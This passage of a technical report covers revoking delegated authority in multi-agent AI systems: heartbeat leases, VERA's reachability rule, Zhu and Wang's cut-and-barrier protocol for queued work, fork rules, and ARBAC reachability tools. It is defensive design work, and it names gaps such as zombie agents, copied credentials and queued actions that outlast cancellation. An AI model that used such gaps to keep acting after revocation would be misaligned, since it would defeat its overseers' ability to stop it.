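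The scheme resembles a lease that only the parent can renew, except that any server can check the renewal without contacting a central service. As with a lease, if Birch loses its connection to Atlas, servers refuse it as if someone had revoked it. Preparing heartbeats in advance, allowing a grace period and using several delivery routes reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01% under extreme packet loss. The first two measures presumably also let a zombie run for longer.

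Atlas, the parent, can keep sending heartbeats while it misbehaves, so somebody still has to notice and stop it. An attacker who copied Atlas's heartbeat key could send them too, even after Atlas had stopped. Servers would then need a message telling them to reject the key, so Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware.

Every agent in this design has one parent, as every membership does in RDM2000's tree. When Atlas stops, the credential it gave Birch stops working, even if another agent still needs Birch.

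### Keeping agents that somebody else has authorized

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes a system that revokes a single delegation instead of an agent and everything below it. Suppose the police department authorizes Atlas and another agent, Dogwood. Both delegate to Birch, and Birch delegates to Cedar. The department then withdraws Atlas's delegation to Birch.

VERA starts from the roots, which are the authorities that every participant trusts. Here the only root is the department. VERA finds every agent that it can reach from a root by following delegations, then repeats the search without the revoked delegation. The agents that appear only in the first search lose their access:

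T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

G is the network of delegations, e is the revoked delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents reachable from a root. In the example, VERA can still reach Birch and Cedar through Dogwood, so T is empty and no agent loses access.

Simpler methods can make two errors, the first of which Liu and colleagues call over-revocation. A tree cascade removes the agent that received the revoked delegation and every agent below it, so Birch and Cedar would lose access that Dogwood still gives them. RDM2000's cascade also works downwards, but it doesn't make this error because no membership can have two delegators.

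The second error is under-revocation. Suppose that Dogwood had never delegated to Birch, and that Cedar belonged to an outside forensic laboratory. Birch and Cedar should then both lose their access, but a cascade through the department's own records would remove Birch's and miss Cedar's. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make the general point that an organization can act on the whole system alone when it governs every agent, but not once other organizations' agents join.

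VERA decides who keeps access much as DW-RBAC does, by looking for a remaining chain from the owner of the right. In DW-RBAC's five-person example, VERA's formula would also remove B and keep C, D and E. The example includes a circle of delegations, which VERA doesn't allow, so VERA would first have to record it as a series of separate events. VERA also has no weights, so it wouldn't reduce how far the remaining three could delegate.

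Liu and colleagues cite DW-RBAC as a design for one organization with a central engine, and don't refer to RDM2000. Their main addition is evidence that lets another organization check a revocation for itself. When the laboratory's server receives a revocation, it also receives:

- a list of the agents that lose access, with a signed record of every delegation each of them has accepted;
- a list of the agents that keep access, with an unrevoked path from a root to each of them;
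- a signed roster of all the agents that had access before.

Every agent on the roster must be on exactly one of the two lists, and any unrevoked delegation to a removed agent must come from another removed agent. The department therefore can't hide Dogwood's delegation to make Birch look unsupported, because Birch's signed record includes it. Checking this evidence took about half a second for 2,000 agents. A server must do this once per revocation, not at every tool call.

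### The VERA replay study

To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues built workflows in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They used 25 combinations of workflow and input: seven fixed workflows and 18 versions of a customer-support workflow. They ran each combination 20 times, recorded which agents called which, and turned the calls into 2,000 signed delegations. They then worked out what each method would do if someone withdrew a delegation.

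Thirteen of the 25 cells contained an agent with more than one delegator, and in eight of those cells the agent was shared across organizations. In all 320 withdrawals where the agent had another delegator, VERA kept the agent and the tree cascade removed it.

That contrast follows from the definitions, because a tree cascade always removes the agent at the end of the revoked delegation. The repeated runs were also deterministic, so the 320 cases are probably repeats of only 16 distinct cases.

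Across 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade confined to one organization did so in 49.0%. The confined cascade left agents with access they should have lost in all 880 cases where the effects crossed an organizational boundary. VERA was right every time, but that result is less informative than the simpler methods' failure rates because the researchers used VERA's own formula to define the right answer. The useful result for VERA is that its signed evidence reproduced that answer in all 500 runs. The checker also rejected all 260 attempts to leave out a delegation.

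The researchers designed these workloads, so the percentages don't measure how common shared agents are in practice. They also examined the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and extracted 47 workflow graphs, 31 of which contained a step with more than one parent. A link between two steps isn't always a delegation, but the result suggests that designers shouldn't assume a system's agents form a tree.

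### Revoking several delegations at once

Suppose the department withdraws Atlas's and Dogwood's delegations to Birch at the same moment. If the system evaluates each withdrawal separately, Birch appears to keep its access through the other delegation. Each calculation therefore gives an empty set of agents that lose access, and so does combining them, even though Birch and Cedar now have no authority.

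VERA therefore removes the whole set of revoked delegations, R, before it searches again:

T(R, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ R)

Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut of combining the separate results on 39,991 sets of two to four delegations in random networks. It missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases, and as many as five. An organization is most likely to revoke several delegations together when it closes a project or discovers a stolen key, and after a theft a missed agent could do serious harm.

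The system could also process the revocations one at a time, if it updated the network after each one. Once Atlas's delegation was removed, Dogwood's delegation would be Birch's only remaining support, and revoking it too would give the right result. The error comes from calculating every revocation against the original network.

### The time a revocation takes to arrive

VERA determines who should lose access but leaves delivery of the revocation to another system. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the exposure by adding the delivery time to the time a server relies on an old result, then multiplying the sum by the agent's rate of operations. If Cedar makes two requests a second, the laboratory's server reuses each result for 60 seconds, and the revocation takes five seconds to arrive, Cedar could make 130 requests after it should have lost access.

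Eager enforcement doesn't remove this delay. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates a bank in which a user delegates to one agent, which delegates to a second, which delegates to a third. Eager revocation performed best of the methods compared, but about 15 operations on average still got through while the revocation travelled down the chain.

### Work that is already in a queue

A revocation can reach every agent and still miss work the agents have already handed over. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example that also fits the police department. Atlas, acting for Deloris, queues a request to send case records and reserves a transfer with the service that will send them. Deloris then cancels the task and revokes Atlas's token, and Atlas's process ends. All three steps succeed, but the queue has already accepted the request, so Birch,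 working on another server, can pick it up and complete the transfer.

| What Deloris observes | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task service accepts the cancellation | The service has changed the task's status or tried to | Subagents, queued messages and prepared operations may still take effect |
| Atlas's process ends | That process has stopped | Work and credentials that Atlas sent elsewhere may remain active |
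| The issuer revokes Atlas's token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it may still work, and services may finish requests they have accepted |

Cancellation has this limit in two protocols that agents commonly use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents give each other tasks. According to Zhu and Wang, MCP's specification for long-running tasks treats cancellation as a change of status that takes effect eventually, and A2A specifies only an attempt to cancel. They consider this reasonable because remote work may already be impossible to stop. But a reply to a cancellation request doesn't prove that the work has stopped. For an A2A task, a system would also need evidence that the task had ended or that a service would block its effects, and an account of any tasks passed on to other agents.

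### A cut at the root and a barrier at each service

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that collects this evidence. Each source of authority, or root, has a numbered period called an epoch, and every piece of work records the root and epoch it depends on. If Deloris is the root and her current epoch is 4, she can stop everything that depends on it as follows:

1. A central ledger ends epoch 4. This is the cut. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge authority under that epoch. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and of messages already on their way between them.
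2. Each service learns of the cut and sets up a barrier. It refuses any later action that depends on epoch 4, and records the actions it accepted before the barrier.
3. Each service signs a report on its remaining work. Every message on the ledger's list must have arrived somewhere that a report covers, or a service must have rejected it or let it expire.
4. A verifier combines the reports. It certifies that the work has stopped, reports that some is still active, or reports that it can't tell.

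The cut and the barriers take effect at different times. Suppose the ledger makes the cut at 09:10:00 and the transfer service sets up its barrier at 09:10:04. If the service accepts Birch's request at 09:10:02, the transfer goes ahead, and the service has to record it. A request at 09:10:05 fails. The barrier does the same job as the final check that would have stopped Mark's export, but the protocol also requires proof that every listed service has set up its barrier.

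Step 3 prevents a different mistake. The queue could report that it was empty just after sending a message, and Birch's server could report that it had no work just before receiving that message. Both reports would be correct, but the transfer could still happen.

Birch may also be working for Dogwood on somebody else's authority. The protocol lets Birch continue only after an explicit switch, in which the system must authorize the same remaining operation again under the other root without widening Birch's powers. Otherwise Birch could finish Deloris's transfer just because it had permission to do something else.

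The system also records whether Birch needs both roots or only one. When one root ends, Birch can switch to the other if one is enough, but has to stop if it needs both. VERA's formula covers only the case where one root is enough.

Zhu and Wang cite RDM2000 and DW-RBAC as models that determine which authority survives a revocation, and say VERA determines this more precisely for agents. Their own protocol takes the surviving authority as given and adds a way to block or account for work that had already begun.

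The certificate covers only the services on the list. If one of them can't report its remaining work or set up a barrier, the verifier must return an inconclusive result, possibly forever. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier could do better, because a service with a hidden delayed action may look exactly like one with none. An organization would therefore have to choose services that can supply this evidence before giving agents access to them.

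### The 17 test runs

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol in 17 cases. All 17 had the outcome they had specified, but that includes cases designed to let a late effect through. Seven of them tested whether an action scheduled before the shutdown could still take effect afterwards:

| What the system did | Cases | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Went through in both |
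| Cancelled the task and made the cut, but set up no barrier | 1 | Went through |
| Cancelled the task, made the cut and set up the barrier | 2 | Failed in both |
| Restarted after the cut and the barrier | 1 | Failed |
| Received the action from a process that had loaded its data before the cut | 1 | Failed |

The first three rows use the same kind of scheduled action and the same order of events, so the barrier explains the difference in their results. The cut alone prevented new authority, but the service still accepted the action already waiting.

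The other ten cases tested the reports and the certificate. In two, the verifier correctly reported the outcome as undetermined because a service was opaque or had no barrier. In two more, it reported work that was still active. One case tested moving work to another root, and another tested accounting for two actions the service had accepted before its barrier. The remaining four tested repeated certificate requests, authority that required two roots, an unregistered message, and an attempt to reopen a finished transfer. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records.

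These tests ran on local software, without real MCP or A2A services, and used harmless records in place of real payments or messages. Zhu and Wang analysed process exit and token revocation in theory but did not measure them. The tests therefore support the order of cut and barrier, but do not show whether outside services would supply the evidence that a certificate needs.

### Agents that fork, replace themselves or roll back

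Zhu and Wang track authority from one version of a self-modifying agent to the next. When an agent forks, it divides only its unused allowance between its successors. If Atlas may export 100 files and has exported 30 when it forks into Birch and Cedar, the two can export at most 70 between them.

The fork also ends Atlas's authority in the same step, whereas in ordinary spawning the supervisor keeps working. To keep supervising, Atlas would presumably have to become one of the successors and take a share of the 70.

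The same rule applies when a new version of Atlas replaces the old one. The protocol activates the new version and retires the old one together, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both running with full authority. If an earlier version is restored, it counts as a new agent and needs fresh authorization, and the 30 exports still count as used.

Dividing an allowance doesn't prevent every harmful combination. If one successor can read confidential files and another can send messages outside the department, together they could leak a file. The protocol therefore requires a single grant to cover the complete action, including the data and its destination.

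Revoking Atlas's authority also stops any descendant that was offline at the time. That descendant fails when it next tries to act, and it can continue only with a new grant from outside the revoked line of descent. This rule is stricter than the takeover in RDM2000, where someone higher on the same delegation path adopts the remaining members. Like RDM2000, the protocol can't represent two agents that merge and combine their authority.

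Zhu and Wang tested 32 decisions through two software interfaces, and all 64 results (28 approvals and 36 refusals) matched the expected ones. The protocol also passed tests with 16 crash points and 32 sequences of competing requests. They then repeated the 32 decisions with one modified agent from each of two public systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. This shows that the protocol can work alongside existing agent software, but gives little evidence about large agent populations that keep changing.

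## Checking that a revocation is complete: an example with seven agents

Zhu and Wang's certificate requires services that can report their remaining work. An organization that records only roles, memberships and delegations has to check a revocation itself, starting by working out which agents should lose the role.

Suppose the police department puts an agent, O, in PC1, the collaborator role on project 1. O coordinates six other agents, which have their own identities and get PC1 by delegation:

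```
      O
     / \
    A   B
   / \ /
  C   D
  |   |
  F   E
```

O delegates to A and B. A delegates to C and D, and B also delegates to D. C then delegates to F, and D to E. Each delegation permits further delegation up to a depth of 3, which E and F have reached. O then finds that A has been copying case files into the wrong project and revokes A's membership.

### Who should lose the role

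| Type of revocation | Agents that lose PC1 | Agents that keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Noncascading | A | O, B, C, D, E, F |
| Cascading to every descendant | A, C, D, E, F | O, B |
| Removing only agents with no other path (VERA's rule) | A, C, F | O, B, D, E |

The last row comes from starting at O and following every delegation except the one from O to A. This reaches B, D and E, so A, C and F have lost their only path from O. Liu and colleagues point out that VERA's two searches take time proportional to the number of agents plus the number of delegations. Even a large network is therefore quick to check.

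An agent that keeps its authority under VERA's rule may no longer be trustworthy. If A was passing on malicious instructions, D may have followed them, even though B still wants D in the role. O would then have to suspend D or end B's delegation to D as well.

### The order of delegation in RDM2000

RDM2000 can't store the network in the diagram, because it forbids delegating a role to a current member.

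If A delegates to D first, the system refuses B's request and records D below A. O's cascading revocation then removes A, C, D, E and F. If B delegates first, the system refuses A's request, and the same revocation removes only A, C and F. Whether D and E keep working can therefore depend on which request arrived a second earlier, even though A and B both tried to delegate the role to D.

The police prototype keeps enough history to repair this. According to Zhang and colleagues, its management screen sorts requests into four folders, for authorized delegations, authorized revocations, pending requests and denied requests. If A was first, B's refused request is in the folder of denied requests. B can repeat it after the revocation, but D then has to delegate to E again, and D and E are without the role in the meantime.

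From here on, the example assumes that B delegated to D first, so O's cascading revocation should remove A, C and F.

### A senior role for C

Suppose that A delegated PC1 to C, and that Deloris, a project lead, then delegated her own role, PL1, to C. A weak cascading revocation of A deletes C's entry for PC1, but C's access doesn't change, because PL1 is senior to PC1.

A cascade that starts from A's membership of PC1 can't end C's membership of PL1. In RDM2000, members can delegate only the role they are using or a junior one, so C can't have received PL1 through A's PC1. A strong cascading revocation wouldn't end C's membership either, because the strong part applies only to A.

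If O tried to strongly revoke C by name, the revocation would fail because O isn't on the delegation path that gave C the senior role.

The example assumes that C was using PC1 when it delegated to F. The delegation tree therefore contains ((C, PC1), (F, PC1)), and the cascade from A reaches F. If C had been using its second role, PL1, the entry would be ((C, PL1), (F, PC1)). F would then belong to the tree that starts with Deloris and would keep its role.

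### An open session for F

F opens a session with PC1 active at 14:00, and O revokes A at 14:10. Under lazy enforcement, F can keep reading case files until its session ends, even if C tries to activate PC1 at 14:12 and the system removes C's entry.

RDM2000's rule for authorizing delegations has the same weakness, because it doesn't check that the delegator's path is still valid. If the limit were 4, F could delegate PC1 to an eighth agent at 14:15. The new agent couldn't use the role, because its first activation would trigger a check of the path through A. But somebody would have one more record to clean up.

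### Five checks in order

An officer who wants to confirm the revocation should write down the expected result first, here that A, C and F lose PC1, and then work through these checks:

1. List everyone who still has the role, explicitly or implicitly. RDM2000's Users function does this by collecting the members of a role and of every role senior to it. For PC1, it should return O, B, D and E, and also C, Deloris and John, who belong to senior roles. C's presence shows that the revocation hasn't ended its access. Under lazy enforcement, the officer must check each delegation path too, or F's old entry will make it look like a current member.
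2. List open sessions and copied credentials. This finds F's session, which the officer should end after removing F's membership, so that F can't open another. A copied credential has no entry of its own, but it may leave traces. If requests in A's name continue after A's process has stopped, another program is probably using its credential.
3. Confirm that each strong revocation changed something. In both ARBAC97 and RDM2000, one senior role outside the revoker's authority can block the whole operation. The officer should look up the memberships again instead of relying on a message that the command has finished.
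4. Look for orphaned grants, whose chain no longer reaches an original member. If O had used a noncascading revocation and hadn't taken over A's delegations, C and F would both be orphans. Checking only whether each agent's delegator is still a member would find C but miss F, because F's delegator, C, is still there. The officer has to follow each path all the way to O, and then remove the orphans or find them a new delegator.
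5. Ask whether anyone can grant the role again. B can delegate PC1 to A as soon as O has revoked it, since A still meets the condition for receiving it. D can do the same, and C can use PL1 to restore A or F.

The first four checks cover the current records, while the fifth covers every future state the rules allow. The regrant may take several steps by different people. Researchers have developed a method for this problem in ARBAC97.

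### What reachability analysis asks

User-role reachability analysis determines whether a given group of people can put a given user into a given role by any sequence of assignments and revocations the rules allow. Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues (2006), in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, connect it to planning in artificial intelligence, where a program looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal.

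*Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2008) defines the problem by four inputs: the current memberships, the rules, a set of trusted users, and a question such as whether Bob can join PL1. The answer is yes if the other users, acting together, can bring about the membership while the trusted users do nothing. The role hierarchy and each role's permissions stay fixed, because Jha and colleagues assume that only trusted users can change them.

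One of the examples in ARBAC97 shows how this works. Bob is in ED, the role for all engineering staff, and Alice is a project security officer. Sandhu and colleagues give her these rules:

- She can make any member of ED an engineer (E1).
- She can make a member of ED a production engineer (PE1) if they aren't a quality engineer (QE1).
- She can make a member of ED a quality engineer if they aren't a production engineer.
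- She can make someone project lead (PL1) if they are both a production engineer and a quality engineer.

Suppose everyone except Alice is trusted. She can add Bob to E1 or leave him out, and can give him PE1, QE1 or neither. None of these six combinations includes both PE1 and QE1, so she can't make him project lead. If the department security officer isn't trusted either, Bob can become project lead, because that officer can assign any member of ED to PL1 directly.

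An officer who revokes one of an agent's roles may make the agent eligible for another. *Cree* (Shahen, Niu and Tripunitara) describes a hospital where Bob is both a surgeon and a physician. Alice, a director, can make someone a consulting physician only if they are a surgeon and not a physician, so she must revoke Bob's physician role before she can assign him the new one.

### How hard the question is

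Six combinations are easy to list, but the number can double with each additional role. With 30 roles, one user could have more than a billion combinations. Jha and colleagues show how the difficulty depends on the rules:

| What the policy allows | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Conditions that forbid certain roles, and revocation | PSPACE-complete |
| Conditions that forbid certain roles, but no revocation | NP-complete |
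| Revocation, and conditions that only require roles | Solvable in linear time |
| Revocation, and no conditions on assignment | Solvable in polynomial time |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all of them quickly. Sasturkar and colleagues also proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for ARBAC policies. Without revocation, a user can gain each role only once, so any successful sequence of role changes is short enough to check quickly. With revocation, the shortest successful sequence may be exponentially long.

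The linear case is easy because having more roles never disqualifies anyone. An analyst can ignore revocations and keep adding every role the user qualifies for until nothing changes. If two particular roles can't be held together, having more roles can disqualify a user, because the ban works like a condition that forbids a role. Such bans don't make the problem in the last row hard.

A frozen role stops a user from regaining a role after a revocation. It relies on a condition that forbids a role, so adding a frozen role can move a policy from the linear case to the PSPACE-complete one. Frozen roles are still worth having, because the classification describes the worst cases and many real policies are much easier to check.

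### What existing tools can decide

Jha and colleagues tested the general-purpose programs NuSMV, a model checker that explores a system's possible states, and XSB, a logic programming system. They first removed rules that could never apply or were irrelevant to the question. In a policy with 100 roles, this reduced 250 rules to 20, and both programs finished in under a second. With 25 roles and 57 remaining rules, NuSMV took 73 seconds and XSB ran out of memory.

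Later tools handle much larger policies. Ferrara, Madhusudan and colleagues, in *Vac*, present a tool that works in stages:

1. It removes roles, rules and users that can't affect the answer.
2. It analyses a simplified model that allows at least everything the real policy allows. If nobody can reach the role there, nobody can reach it in the real policy.
3. If that doesn't settle the question, it searches for a short sequence that reaches the role. If it finds one, it shows the steps.
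4. If it finds none, it runs a complete analysis.

Vac took under two seconds on artificial policies with up to 40,000 roles and 200,000 rules. But the role being checked was reachable in all of them, and the first stage left at most four roles, so these times are weak evidence of Vac's speed on policies that are harder to simplify. Better evidence comes from a policy based on a real bank, with 531 roles and 2,000 users, where Vac proved a role unreachable in about a quarter of a second.

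Other tools check related properties. *MOHAWK*, by Jayaraman, Tripunitara and colleagues, concentrates on finding errors with searches of bounded length. A search that finds nothing proves the policy safe only if the bound is high enough. RBAC-PAT, by Gofman, Luo and colleagues, also analyses availability, which means that a group of administrators can't remove a user from a role. An officer could use it to check whether a revocation can succeed before attempting it. Cree handles roles and rules that apply only at certain times, so it can check whether Bob could be a consulting physician between 8:00 and noon.

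### Applying the analysis to agents that delegate

Most of this work assumes that administrators' own roles never change, so a tool needs to follow only the user in question. The assumption fails under delegation, because an agent that receives PC1 may then be able to grant it. In *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato drop the assumption and prove that following k + 1 users is always enough, where k is the number of roles whose members can grant or revoke roles.

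Their proof starts with any sequence that puts the target user in the role. A helper is necessary only if they are the only member of a role needed to authorize some step. The proof deletes every role change of the other helpers, and every change a necessary helper makes after the last step that needs them. Each remaining helper then corresponds to a different granting role, which leaves at most k helpers and the target.

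If only members of PC1 and PL1 could grant or revoke roles, a tool would need to track only three agents at a time, no matter how many there were. It would also need only three agents with each starting combination of roles, so three newly spawned agents could represent any number of them. ASASP, a tool from the Italian research institute FBK, can also certify a policy as safe without knowing how many users there will be.

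These tools don't accept RDM2000's rules, so somebody would have to translate them. For example, can_delegate(PC1, SPAWNED, 3) lets members of PC1 delegate it to any agent in the supporting role SPAWNED. It would become an assignment rule without the depth limit of 3. The translation would also drop expiry dates and let any member of PC1 revoke any other member. Since these changes only add possible actions, a role that is unreachable in the translated policy is also unreachable in the real one. If a tool reports that a role is reachable, that could be a false alarm, and the officer would have to check whether the real rules allow each step.

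Creating a role for each job, such as RUN17, could make the analysis much harder if the department treats the job number as a parameter with no upper limit. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (2021) cites a proof that reachability is undecidable for ARBAC policies whose parameters have infinite types, so no algorithm can decide every case. The department can avoid this problem by using a fixed set of job roles.

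Suppose the officer trusts O and the service that registers agents, and asks whether A can regain PC1. A can, in one step, because B can delegate it. If every rule for delegating PC1 requires membership of SPAWNED, the officer can remove A from SPAWNED and ask again. The answer is now no, because only the trusted service could put A back. But any agents that A spawned and hadn't yet given PC1 are still in SPAWNED, so the officer has to ask the same question about each of them.
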